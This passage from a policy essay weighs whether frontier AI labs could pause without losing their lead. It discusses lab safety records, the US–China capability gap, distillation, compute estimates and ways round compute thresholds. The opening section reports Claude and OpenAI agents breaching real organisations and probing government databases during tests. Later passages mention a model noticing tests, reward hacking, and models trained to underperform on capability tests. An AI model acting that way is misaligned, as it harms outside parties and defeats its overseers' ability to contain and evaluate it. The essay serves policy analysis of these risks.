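Anthropic had similar failures. Three Claude models broke into real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the large companies, says that OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, without the company's knowledge.

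The leaders have more opportunities for this sort of accident than the followers do, because they have the most capable agents and run the most demanding cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also disclosed its own breaches, and a company with weaker monitoring might never have noticed them. The incidents therefore don't show that the leaders are more dangerous than the followers, but they do show that the two companies with the highest safety grades could not reliably contain their own models. Their level of care is the highest available, but it is still low in absolute terms.

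Accounts from people who have worked inside the companies are mixed. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn, saying that the companies building AI aren't being nearly careful enough. OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's technical staff have a much better sense of responsibility than people at other laboratories but still greatly underestimate the problem. He describes a common belief there that the company will muddle through because it operates better than its rivals.

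### The costs they have accepted

Spending is better evidence of care than talk. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions from the previous year that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal. The company helped to pass SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was politically unpopular. It put aggressive biological safeguards on its models, declined to sell to companies based in China and supported controls on exporting chips there. In April it delayed the wide release of Claude Mythos, giving it at first to only a few trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The Pentagon banned the company for a time over disagreements about AI safety. Anthropic also gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

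Anthropic announced further steps in November. Besides delaying its next pretraining run, it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It has also put general releases of further frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to the company. OpenAI paused its largest training run for several weeks over the summer after finding how good Astra was at hacking, a pause Rodriguez calls expensive and admirable.

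Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's choices had substantial downsides but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled them. Calvin's list suggests otherwise, since it includes deals for $500 billion of compute, an in-house chip team, and heavy internal use of compute to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That is true but doesn't really answer the point, because a frontier developer's ordinary business is to make AI more capable quickly.

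I think Anthropic's sacrifices show that it takes the risks more seriously than a company interested only in profit would. The reviewers found no safety progress to highlight at xAI or DeepSeek, let alone a comparable list of sacrifices. But Anthropic's sacrifices don't show that it would give up its place among the leaders, since it has kept that place while making all of them.

### How a careful leader is supposed to help

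Even if the leaders are more careful, the argument holds only if their care reduces the danger. It could do so in several ways besides making their own systems safer.

A careful developer with the strongest models can help safety through research. It can study problems that weaker models don't have, such as Astra's habit of noticing tests, and publish methods that others use. Amodei adds that the same systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that someone else has built carelessly or uses maliciously. These are weaker reasons to want a careful company in front if the strongest models aren't good at safety work, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A company a few months behind would also meet most of the same problems a few months later, and outside researchers could study them sooner if the leader gave them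 access.

Anthropic has long accepted that being at the frontier has downsides. Its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company might prefer progress to slow down but has to prepare for the outcomes it anticipates, "not the ones we hope for." Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead also accelerates the field. So some of a careful leader's safety research goes to offset danger that its own speed has created, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

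A leader can also influence the law. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, and that other stakeholders limited it. Critics see the leading companies' influence as the problem. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that rules aimed at laboratories that can afford armies of lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out.

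A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices in September gave the critics something specific to object to. It would have overridden parts of state law in exchange for federal rules that Mowshowitz did not consider clearly better than passing nothing. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the text. Under Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model.

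By December members of Congress had gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills, each of which would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's public warnings may have made Congress more receptive to these bills, but the legislators who wrote them did not need to follow the leader's draft. Influence in Washington also does not seem to depend on having the best model, since Meta and xAI signed the White House accord on AI safety in September alongside the three leaders.

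### The race to the top

Amodei puts the most emphasis on influencing other companies, which he calls the "race to the top". He means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting competition spread it, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. In his September essay, he said the aim was to get AI companies to compete on safety.

Amodei's main example in November was recruiting. Many of Anthropic's hires join partly because of some responsible practice the company is known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure.

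The mechanism is plausible, and it could work as long as rivals want the same staff as Anthropic, even if they don't share its concern. But the evidence is one chief executive's account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries slightly that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is proud of, which may give rivals a false impression of how much a practice matters to recruits.

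In at least one public case, a company has matched a rival's safety commitment. Anthropic committed in September to embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI then did the same. Mowshowitz finds that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both want to protect their intellectual property. Meanwhile, four companies have weakened their pledges to pause. Competition can evidently lower standards as easily as raise them, and perhaps more easily when the standards are burdensome.

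The important question for a partial pause is whether a company must be in the lead to have this influence. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said on 29 September that it must. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, quotes her as saying "You can't do safety from second place". If she is right, a careful company that pauses and drops to second place loses its chance of building the decisive system and most of its power to improve other companies' systems.

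Her own chief executive doesn't go that far. Amodei told Calvin in October that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" at the frontier, and agreed that the company could have handled Heck's remark better. A month later he added in a footnote that, contrary to a common assumption, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though "not quite as powerfully". Mowshowitz argues that if a company can set an example from second or joint first place, Anthropic doesn't need to race to superintelligence to set one. He also argues that its racing induces others to race, and he thinks the "top" it is heading for is woefully inadequate.

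Anthropic's earlier reputation makes Heck's claim harder to accept. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only second-best models. If that is accurate, Anthropic once expected to do useful safety work without pushing the frontier, which Heck now rules out.

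I agree with Mowshowitz on this narrow point. Recruits consider more than whose model is best this month, and a company three months behind can still publish research or open itself to evaluators. Even organisations with no frontier model try to exert the same pressure. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades for that purpose, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes his tracker will start a race to the top. A short pause risks only dropping a company to second place, whereas falling years behind would make it hard to hire the best people and leave the company with little to teach about the newest models.

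### How large the gap in care is

The answer depends on who would take the lead. Of the three current leaders, Anthropic has the best record, but it scored only 0.65 points out of 4 above Google DeepMind, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have had containment failures. If Anthropic paused alone and one of the other two moved ahead, I would expect a small loss in safety from having a less careful leader. Google would concern me more, because the reviewers could not tell which of its internal bodies could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

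The evidence for a gap between the leaders and xAI is much better. The index, xAI's lack of a visible safety team and the reward-hacking results all support this, though xAI is only one company and its ranking was quite different seven months earlier. Meta is harder to place because it has a published framework and a rising grade, and I don't think anyone has shown that it is much worse than Google.

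Chinese developers matter most to the argument about countries, but the evidence about them is the thinnest. DeepSeek failed the assessment, while Z.ai and Alibaba passed and finished above xAI. Two of the three did not answer the questionnaire. The reviewers criticised the Chinese developers' habit of leaving safety to the government as "complete passivity", but companies that do what their government tells them could quickly become more or less careful if Beijing decided they should.

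None of this evidence shows how much the chance of catastrophe depends on who gets there first, which is what the break-even calculation needs. A two-point difference in grades might mean a large difference in that chance, or almost none if every company's methods would fail on a sufficiently capable system. The low marks for existential safety make the second possibility hard to rule out. Someone who opposes a partial pause because they think the present leaders are much safer than their rivals is therefore relying mostly on judgement about the people involved. There is good evidence only for the weaker claim that the leaders are somewhat more careful than their worst rivals.

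## How large the lead is and how fast it would shrink

American companies are usually weeks apart, and the United States is months ahead of China. A pause that drops one company out of first place might therefore barely reduce the national lead.

### The lead between American companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines AI models' results on many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 more times, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 stayed on top the longest, for just over three months.

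A stay at the top ends as soon as another model scores slightly higher, so its length shows how often the order changes, but not how far the new leader is ahead of the company it overtook. With this many changes among a handful of companies, a company that loses first place often gets it back.

Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the median stay in first place. The company may miss a turn in first place because of the delay, but it could easily have lost that turn anyway. A six-month halt is much riskier. At the usual rate, first place would change hands three or four times in that period, and a company whose rivals are only a few months behind would probably lose the lead and not regain it until well after the halt. The company could cheaply make up some of the ground by learning from whatever its rivals released in the meantime, but nobody knows how much.

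### The lead over China

Epoch AI uses the same index to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time since that date. It averaged seven months up to December 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

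The scores are less precise than they appear. Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, a score of 145.3, with a plausible range from 139.8 to 153.2. That range includes the scores of o3 (146.8) and OpenAI's December release, GPT-5.2 (152.0). Averaging over three years smooths out much of this noise, so the seven-month figure is more reliable than the gap on any particular day.

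Other estimates are similar, but they varied during 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. By November the trend may have reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

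All these figures are based on release dates, which can understate the American lead. American companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs as soon as they can. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to the American lead for this reason, bringing it to about nine months.

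The measured lead also shifts with each major release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index of model intelligence run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX had released newer models. China would have seemed to have almost caught up in July, but to be well behind two months later.

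scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier). A country deciding whether to pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, but published figures are usually backward-looking because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast. The two gaps are equal only if the follower advances from its current level to today's frontier as fast as the leader did.

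### A simple calculation

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps advancing at the normal frontier pace. If all American developers work at half speed for six months, they make three months of normal progress while China makes six, so the lead falls to four months. If they stop completely for six months, it falls to one month.

The general formula is

lead afterwards = lead before − (follower's pace − leader's pace) × length of the slowdown

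where a pace of 1 is the normal speed of the frontier. At half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. After a full stop it lasts seven.

Amodei makes much the same argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that the lead over authoritarian countries limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slowed by more than their lead, he argues, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

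Tracking the lead during a pause would require a better measure than the backward-looking gap. If the Americans stopped completely, China would still reach each existing American level seven months after the Americans did. Epoch's method would therefore give a gap of seven months for the first six months of the pause, then zero in the seventh, when China drew level. A government that relied on this figure could lose nearly all of its lead before noticing any change.

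### Drafting

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that China would keep up its pace. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who is drafting, or riding close behind the leader, where lower wind resistance makes it much easier to keep up. A developer in that position can copy the leader's proven methods for saving compute or read about promising techniques in blog posts. It can also buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less money by waiting a few months. Spies can also steal secrets or model weights.

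Distillation, the channel that gets the most attention, means prompting one model for outputs that a developer can use to train another (Toner, 2026). Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts. In a later report, in September 2026, it linked more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

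Distillation saves compute because a follower can train on the leader's successful answers and skip much of the trial and error that frontier development now requires. That trial and error happens in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task such as a hard maths problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. American companies use more than half their computing resources for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples generated by the company's most powerful model.

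ChinaTalk considers an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the best work so far on how much this is worth. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to about 6.5 months.

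A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, each one adds about 3.25 months. Distillation then cancels two of the four doublings, so 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares its effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The remaining 6.5 months match the observed gap well, but the match supports the calculation less strongly than it seems to. IFP had little evidence for the distillation figure and relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek. The calculation also leaves out talent, theft and shared ideas, and its errors could cancel out. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because it includes much more than distillation.

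Chinese developers also make discoveries. Fortune (2025) cites a paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that some were new to the field. ChinaTalk replies that such discoveries spread to American companies too and that American innovations far outnumber them. It also doubts that a developer with less compute would find better methods faster, since that developer can run fewer experiments. This is a fair reply to the claim that China's efficiency makes up for its lack of chips, but it doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would progress if American ones stopped.

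In the early months of a stop, China might hardly slow down. A follower seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to copy, mostly from models already on sale. Copying becomes less useful only as the follower gets closer, which makes it harder for China to overtake than to catch up. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever lead to surpassing it.

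The table repeats the earlier calculation with a follower that depends on drafting. It assumes, purely for illustration, that half of China's pace comes from drafting when China is seven months behind, and that this half shrinks in proportion to the gap.

| American slowdown | Lead left if China keeps full pace | Lead left if half of China's pace came from drafting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half speed for 6 months | 4 months | 4.6 months |
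| Full stop for 6 months | 1 month | 2.1 months |
| Half speed for 12 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Full stop for 12 months | China ahead by 5 months | China ahead by 1.1 months |

Over six months, drafting saves the United States only about a month of lead, even though half of China's pace depends on it. Over 12 months it makes a big difference, because China spends more of that time with little left to copy. With these numbers, American developers could work at half speed indefinitely without losing the lead, since China's own efforts would only match theirs. This is less reassuring if the concern is China getting close rather than getting ahead, because in Gan's model global risk could rise when a less careful follower got close to the leader without passing it.

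### What the compute advantage can buy

Parrack (2026) argues that a larger supply of chips may also let the United States slow down and speed up again later. His paper, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, is an October analysis for the research organisation Forethought. It considers pacing, meaning something like a cap on the compute that developers use for research while they go on selling their existing models. Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety and examines only whether the United States could do it and keep its lead.

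Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a company run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks, so he thinks a 3.5-fold advantage may make research only about 1.9 times faster at equal capability.

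This is close to a square-root rule, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. If that rule holds for smaller changes, a company that halves its research compute would still work at about 71% of its former speed. Six months at that speed would shrink its lead by about 1.8 months, compared with three months in the half-speed example. A cap on compute therefore slows research by a smaller proportion than it cuts compute, which helps preserve the lead but leaves less extra time for safety work.

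The same reasoning suggests that an American company could match a Chinese rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Parrack also considers a case where the faster research never happens and the two countries end up roughly level. Even then, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses: (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17.

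That figure treats the United States as one research programme, but several American companies compete with one another, and each needs enough research compute to keep up. A binding national cap could limit them all, but a company that capped itself could not count on the others to leave their chips idle. Having many AI workers is also a military and economic advantage, but that advantage doesn't prevent a less careful developer from building a dangerous system.

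Parrack adds that pacing might not slow a company much in practice. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and steadier work might have avoided some of that. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much time a slower company would save.

### Why the compute figures differ

The published ratios vary enormously, mostly because they count different things.

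| What the ratio compares | American advantage | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production of AI computing power | 50 to 100 times | IFP |
| Compute available to the top developers, including rented compute | About 16 times | ChinaTalk, citing IFP |
| Compute available to each country | About 10 times | IFP |
| Compute in each country | About 9 times | Parrack |
| Compute of one leading American company and its Chinese counterpart | About 3.5 times | Parrack |

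China has access to much more computing power than it produces because it also uses American chips, which it buys legally, smuggles in or rents abroad. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power therefore falls from at least 50 to about 10 when it counts access instead of production. The national estimates are close, and the difference between Parrack's 9 and IFP's 10 probably reflects no real disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also gave 10 in late 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4, but those shares were for May 2025.

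The company figures are harder to reconcile because they depend heavily on which Chinese companies are included. Large companies like Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money than start-ups like MiniMax. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. The ratio would presumably be much smaller in a comparison with Alibaba.

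The choice of ratio affects the conclusion. At 3.25 months per doubling, a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of 13 months, but a 3.5-fold advantage gives only about six. If distillation cut that shorter lead by 6.5 months, China would already be slightly ahead, which no one observes. Either distillation recovers less time than IFP thinks, or 3.5 understates the advantage that produces the lead. In both cases, combining IFP's estimates in months with Parrack's ratio would not produce a sensible forecast.

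### Limiting compute or delaying releases

Slowing research and holding back finished models would affect China differently. ChinaTalk compares these two policies and concludes that the United States could probably do either without losing its lead, and perhaps without an agreement with China.

The first policy limits what companies can use to make progress, such as compute or AI systems that do AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to remove a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability needs a multiple of the compute used for the step before. IFP's figures show how this might work. If American developers permanently gave up half their compute, their compute advantage would eventually fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and their lead from 13 months to just under ten. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would fall to 6.5 months, which distillation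 could then eliminate, so the argument supports a large cut but not an unlimited one.

Under the second policy, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before release. Suppose drafting, or learning from released American models, puts Chinese developers about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies then hold each model back for another six months. Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap may stay the same or even widen. The gap would probably appear to have closed, at least for a while, because measures based on release dates would leave out the stronger models that American companies had not yet released.

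A release delay therefore protects the lead better than a limit on compute, but it does less to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing at OpenAI, so a later release date would not have stopped them. IFP also warns that a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells could concentrate power in that company. A delay is more useful against misuse, because it gives defenders time to fix software before attackers get a model that can find its flaws.

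ChinaTalk accepts that a release delay isn't really pacing, since it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A government could limit research compute and also require longer testing before release, so that Chinese developers had less to copy while American ones were going slowly. American companies would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

### What could upset the estimates

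These estimates assume that the United States keeps its advantage in chips. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, so American policy can speed China up or slow it down. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China in January but tightened its rules on renting chips in the autumn. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

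China is unlikely to replace those chips with its own within the next year. Huawei's next accelerator offers 2 petaflops (a measure of calculating speed) in the low-precision arithmetic often used to run models, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, still to be catching up in 2027 and 2028. China's other advantages probably matter less over such a short period. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn it into useful compute without advanced chips and memory. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

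IFP estimates the lead at eight months and thinks it could grow to more than two years in the best case. Countering distillation would add about seven months, according to an American industry estimate, so at least nine more would have to come mainly from tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. This looks optimistic, because Allen judged in the 2025 paper that Fortune cites that even the toughest export controls could not realistically keep China more than one or two years behind. Anthropic also expects controls to decide the outcome, and it describes a possible 2028 in which the US government leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. However, Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

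The estimates also assume that nobody steals the leading models. IFP says that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. One theft could erase a lead of any length overnight. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" for this reason and wants to use the time gained from pacing to improve security. A company that pauses without doing so leaves its best model exposed for longer, with nothing newer to fall back on.

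Defences against distillation have improved more quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people harvesting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers get by 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to below 1%. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

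The defences also work less well for programming. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see what it does even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese developer can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. In ChinaTalk's view, China has drawn most on American work in coding, and is closest to the United States there. This matters for a pause because AI research is mostly software work, so a follower can use copied coding skills to speed up its own research.

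Cutting China off could also encourage its developers to be more original. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it did not close the gap between originality and imitation. If the best Chinese companies now stop copying, they may fall further behind at first but have a better chance of overtaking later. A lead that looks safer in 2027 might then be less safe by the end of the decade, though this is only a guess.

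A jump in capability from AI-driven research would change this calculation more than anything else. If China's pace doubled during a full American stop, the United States would lose 12 months of lead in six months and end up five months behind. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, worries that Chinese developers are locking in gains from American models just as AI may start to speed up its own development. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

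So far there is little sign of such a jump. IFP notes that progress appears faster in Anthropic's tests since its recent Mythos models, but Epoch's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If a jump does come, the developer with the best models and the most compute should normally get it first, which would favour the United States unless it had already paused. Pausing at the last moment would be more valuable because the leader would stop just before the most dangerous period, but also riskier because each month it gave up would matter far more than a month does today.

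### Leads, rivals and care

Almost all of this work treats China as the rival. IFP, Parrack and ChinaTalk ask whether the United States would stay ahead, but none of them measures how careful the developers in either country are. A smaller American lead, or even a Chinese lead, would not by itself mean that less careful people have more influence, and the evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is thin.

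It is also unclear how much of a lead the United States needs. When Qian asked people in Washington how much further ahead they wanted to get before slowing down, none had a clear answer. She suspects that fear of China would make any lead feel too small. Anyone who wants to use part of the lead for safety should therefore say in advance how many months they are willing to give up, or the condition for slowing down may never be met.

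The studies are encouraging about a slowdown that covers the whole American frontier, but much less so about one company stopping alone. Anthropic's nearest rivals, OpenAI and Google, have no comparable shortage of chips and presumably depend much less on copying Claude. The simple calculation, which assumes the follower keeps going at full pace, therefore fits them much better than it fits China, and it implies that a company with a lead of a few weeks would lose it within a few weeks of stopping.

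## How a partial pause can be got round

A developer can keep improving its models during a pause by doing work that the rule doesn't cover, or by breaking the rule in secret. If every developer can use a loophole, the pause delays progress less, but the developers stay in roughly the same order. If only some are able or willing to use it, they advance relative to the rest.

### Work the rule does not cover

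Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before they answer. A ban on large pretraining runs would also exempt reinforcement learning and related techniques, which now use more than half of American companies' compute.

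Each round of this work can also improve the next. In *Ban the H20*, Somala describes a loop in which a reasoning model produces good examples, the developer uses them to improve the underlying model, and the improved model then produces better examples. No step requires a larger pretraining run than the last. For reasons like this, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on running models, and possibly on algorithmic research, alongside limits on training.

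Every frontier developer can improve its models after pretraining, and the companies with the best models and the most compute probably gain the most from doing so. If anything, this loophole protects the current leaders. In a voluntary pause, however, it could hurt them, because a scrupulous leader might hold back on post-training too while its rivals continued it.

Better algorithms help a wider group, since anyone who reads about a published method can use it. A pause on large runs might even push researchers to look for better algorithms.

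A developer could also break one forbidden run into several permitted ones, for instance by training specialised models separately and combining them, or by distilling a large model's abilities into small ones. How much capability it would lose this way is unclear. A regulator can count related runs together, but this is harder if the developer spreads them over many sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement may need to ban research on decentralised training because such methods would endanger verification. Splitting a run to stay under a limit is deliberate evasion, so this route favours the least scrupulous developers much more than post-training does.

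### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

A compute threshold limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like such limits because a developer can use the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run to estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the finished model's capabilities.

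A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models every year, because algorithms and data improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a training run just under the limit would achieve after two years what would have taken nine times the limit at the start, or 27 times after three years. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level within two years.

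The threefold rate is an average of past trends, and the result depends heavily on it. After two years, a run just under the limit could do what had previously taken four times the limit if the yearly gain were twofold, or 25 times if it were fivefold. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress in one step. A regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed schedule would have little warning of another discovery like that.

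People who want limits disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At a threefold yearly gain, that thousandfold difference equals more than six years of progress.

A low limit leaves more room for efficiency gains but forbids more ordinary work. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the lowest limit would stop a developer from training another model on that scale. *AI breakout time* explains that a high limit lets a cheat start from better models and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner, because existing models help researchers build the next ones.

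One remedy, which Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), is an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. The agency couldn't keep lowering it forever. If algorithms keep improving, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

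Another remedy is to limit capability directly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other measurements, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not say what the first limit should be. A capability limit does not weaken automatically as algorithms improve. But perplexity mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining, so the other measurements would have to measure progress made after it. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models, and a company could train a model to do badly on the test.

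### Moving abroad, smuggled chips and rented compute

Belrose predicted in 2023 that the least safety-conscious researchers would leave a country that paused. No frontier pause has been strict enough to test this. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, so a few hundred departures could matter. Most Chinese-origin researchers in the United States have stayed in recent years, but they faced no ban on their work.

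Emigrants would also need chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 went to the large American cloud companies. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A law that applied to American companies wherever they operate could therefore reach most of the world's AI compute, leaving emigrants mostly dependent on Chinese companies or small foreign suppliers. If the law covered only data centres in the US, it would give American companies a reason to train at their foreign sites, which they could do without moving any researchers.

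An American pause wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so they wouldn't need to evade it. But American export controls help to preserve the lead that would let the US pause without being overtaken, and smugglers get round those controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, so even the low estimate is substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

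If each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months of lead, as IFP's estimate implied, losing a third of its compute would set China back about two months. That is enough to affect how long an American pause could last, but much too little to explain how China keeps up.

Legal purchases could do as much to shorten the American lead. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the American rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could permit exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture for itself this year.

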